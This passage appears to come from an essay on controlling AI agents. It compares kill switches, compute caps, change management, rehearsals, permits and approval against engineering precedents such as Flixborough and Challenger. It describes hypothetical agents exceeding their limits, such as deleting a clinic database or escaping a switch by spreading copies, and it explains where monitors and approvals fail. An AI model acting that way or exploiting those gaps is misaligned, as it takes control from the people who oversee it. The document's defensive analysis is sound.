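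Another reply to Byrnes was that every action an AI takes, however original, needs a computer and electricity, so engineers should limit the computing power or electricity available to it and build a switch that can cut off its data centre. The switch should have no network connection. It would be much simpler than the AI, so engineers could use their usual methods to show that it works, even if they could not foresee when anyone would need it.

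The great strength of a cap of this kind is that it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the hazard. It limits how long an agent can run, how many copies can run at once and how much they can spend. But an agent can do a lot of harm with very little computing. The clinic's agent, for example, could delete the database in a second and stay well within its £200 allowance.

A switch also helps only if somebody uses it in time and the agent is still on the computers that the switch controls. Byrnes expects future AIs to act faster than people can follow and to spread around the world. If that is right, people would have to keep the AI on known computers from the start, because a switch for one building cannot stop copies elsewhere. The cap and the network boundary therefore depend on each other.

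### How engineers introduce new work

Engineers also have methods for work that is new to a site. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Nobody with the right training checked the design, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. About two months later the pipe failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

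Accidents like this led to a practice called management of change. The American process safety rule that sets out a chemical plant's duties to contractors also requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Staff whose work the change affects must learn about it before the plant restarts. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the old one's specification.

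A new version of an AI model is a change rather than a replacement in kind, even if its name and price are the same. Carlucci and colleagues note that a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors remain set for the old model. They also found that public documents name someone with authority to widen an agent's use inside a company, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. A change procedure for agents should therefore cover the model, the harness, the tools, the permissions and the systems the agent connects to, and say who can reverse each change.

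Unverified changes may look minor. According to Leveson, NASA introduced a new putty and a new leak test for the shuttle's rocket joints before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, but did not adequately check how they affected safety. A hot gas leak at one of these joints destroyed the shuttle.

Prototypes help when analysis is not enough. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster or higher each time, comparing the measurements with predictions before continuing. The clinic could similarly rehearse the whole migration on spare machines, with a copy of the booking software and an outbox that cannot send anything. If 3,000 texts pile up in the outbox on Thursday, the clinic has found a harmful combination that nobody had to predict. The rehearsal would reveal that the disk empties on restart only if the spare machine had the same kind of disk and somebody restarted it.

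Engineers also reauthorise a job when conditions change. A gas alarm ends a welding permit even if the permit has hours left. The clinic could copy this by recording which programs, network addresses and tables the agent used in the rehearsal. During the real job, the harness would pause the agent and call the technician if the agent tried to use anything not in that record. The harness would have to treat each script the agent writes as a new program. Otherwise, it would miss most departures from the rehearsal because the agent already had permission to run Python.

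Reviewing every change is harder for an agent than for a chemical plant like Flixborough. A plant changes occasionally, so people have weeks to study each change, whereas an agent may change its method every few minutes. If the harness calls the technician each time, approval fatigue will return, and the clinic will lose much of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. The harness should therefore allow ordinary departures from the plan within strict limits and require a person's approval for anything that needs more access or cannot be undone.

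### Which layers survive a surprise

Nobody has tested all the layers against the same set of novel actions, but they can be compared by how much people must foresee for each to work.

| Layer, strongest against novelty first | What people must know beforehand | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on resources and reach | What the job needs | Harm inside the limits, or through a flaw in the boundary |
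| Returning to an earlier state | What they must be able to restore | Leaks, sent messages, anything else that nobody can take back |
| Alarms and inspections for unsafe states | Which states are unacceptable, and how to measure them | States nobody measures, and harm faster than the response |
| Approval against a written scope | Which limits matter, and what an action will do | Actions that look helpful, and limits nobody wrote down |
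| Permits for hazardous steps | Which steps are hazardous | Steps that look routine |
| Lists of forbidden actions | Every harmful action | Anything missing from the list |

Limits come first because they do not depend on the agent's method. No program, however new or clever, can erase an unplugged backup disk. But the boundary has to actually exist, and in Anthropic's test incidents it did not. Recovery comes next because restoring a database works equally well whatever destroyed it.

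Approval could rank higher when the approver is an expert with time to think, since a good engineer may recognise a danger that no rule mentions. The tests of tired people and automated approvers suggest that approvers are not usually in this position. Permits rank low only against actions that nobody foresaw. For a hazard that people already understand, such as deleting the old database, an exact permit may be the clinic's best protection.

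Liability does not fit easily into the order because it acts on companies, not on the agent's actions. It could still help with unforeseen actions if courts define foreseeable harm broadly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents it cannot predict has a reason to invest in limits and recovery.

### Harm through a permitted channel

An agent can cause harm through its output, which the clinic cannot block because the agent is there to produce it. People use agents for code and advice, and both can do damage after the agent has finished.

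Suppose the agent writes a script to remove duplicate appointments every night. The script works for months, but when the clocks go back in autumn, it treats two different hours as the same and deletes genuine appointments. While working, the agent only saved a file it had permission to save.

Amer and colleagues separately analyse the case where the harm lies in the content of a file, such as a script. A monitor can exactly enforce a rule against an action it observes, but here it must judge the content before the file is delivered, and no checker can do that correctly in every case. If the script's later actions also pass through a monitor, exact rules can be applied to those actions.

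So the clinic should keep limits on the script after the agent's own accounts expire. The script can run under an account that can mark appointments as duplicates but not erase them, and the script can stop if it marks more than twenty in one night. The clinic could also ask for something less powerful than a program, such as a table of settings for software it already trusts. Amer and colleagues note that if a program is certain to finish within a known number of steps, a checker can learn what it does by running it. Even then, a test on an ordinary night would not show what the program does when the clocks change.

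Advice is harder to contain, because someone with more access than the agent can act on it. On Sunday evening, the agent might recommend opening the new database to the internet so that doctors can work from home. If the technician, who has an administrator's password, follows the recommendation, the firewall will be opened in a way the agent could not have done itself, although the agent only wrote a report. This resembles the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to misuse its authority on behalf of someone with less, except that a person takes the program's place.

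Amer and colleagues prove that no checker can identify every harmful message to a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly and without limit, but they say their proof does not cover persuading people. A technician, unlike that recipient, can refuse, ask a colleague or try the change on a spare machine. The clinic can help by requiring the same permit for any firewall change, whoever suggested it, and by having someone check the agent's reasons without relying on the agent's summary.

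Lee argues that organisations can review an agent's proposals before acting on them. This applies well to the firewall, because many people know why a medical database should not be reachable from the open internet. It applies less well to advice that is useful because nobody at the organisation could have produced it. Reviewers who cannot tell whether a new design or treatment is sound have to rely on independent experts and small trials, and a trial can miss harm that takes years to appear.
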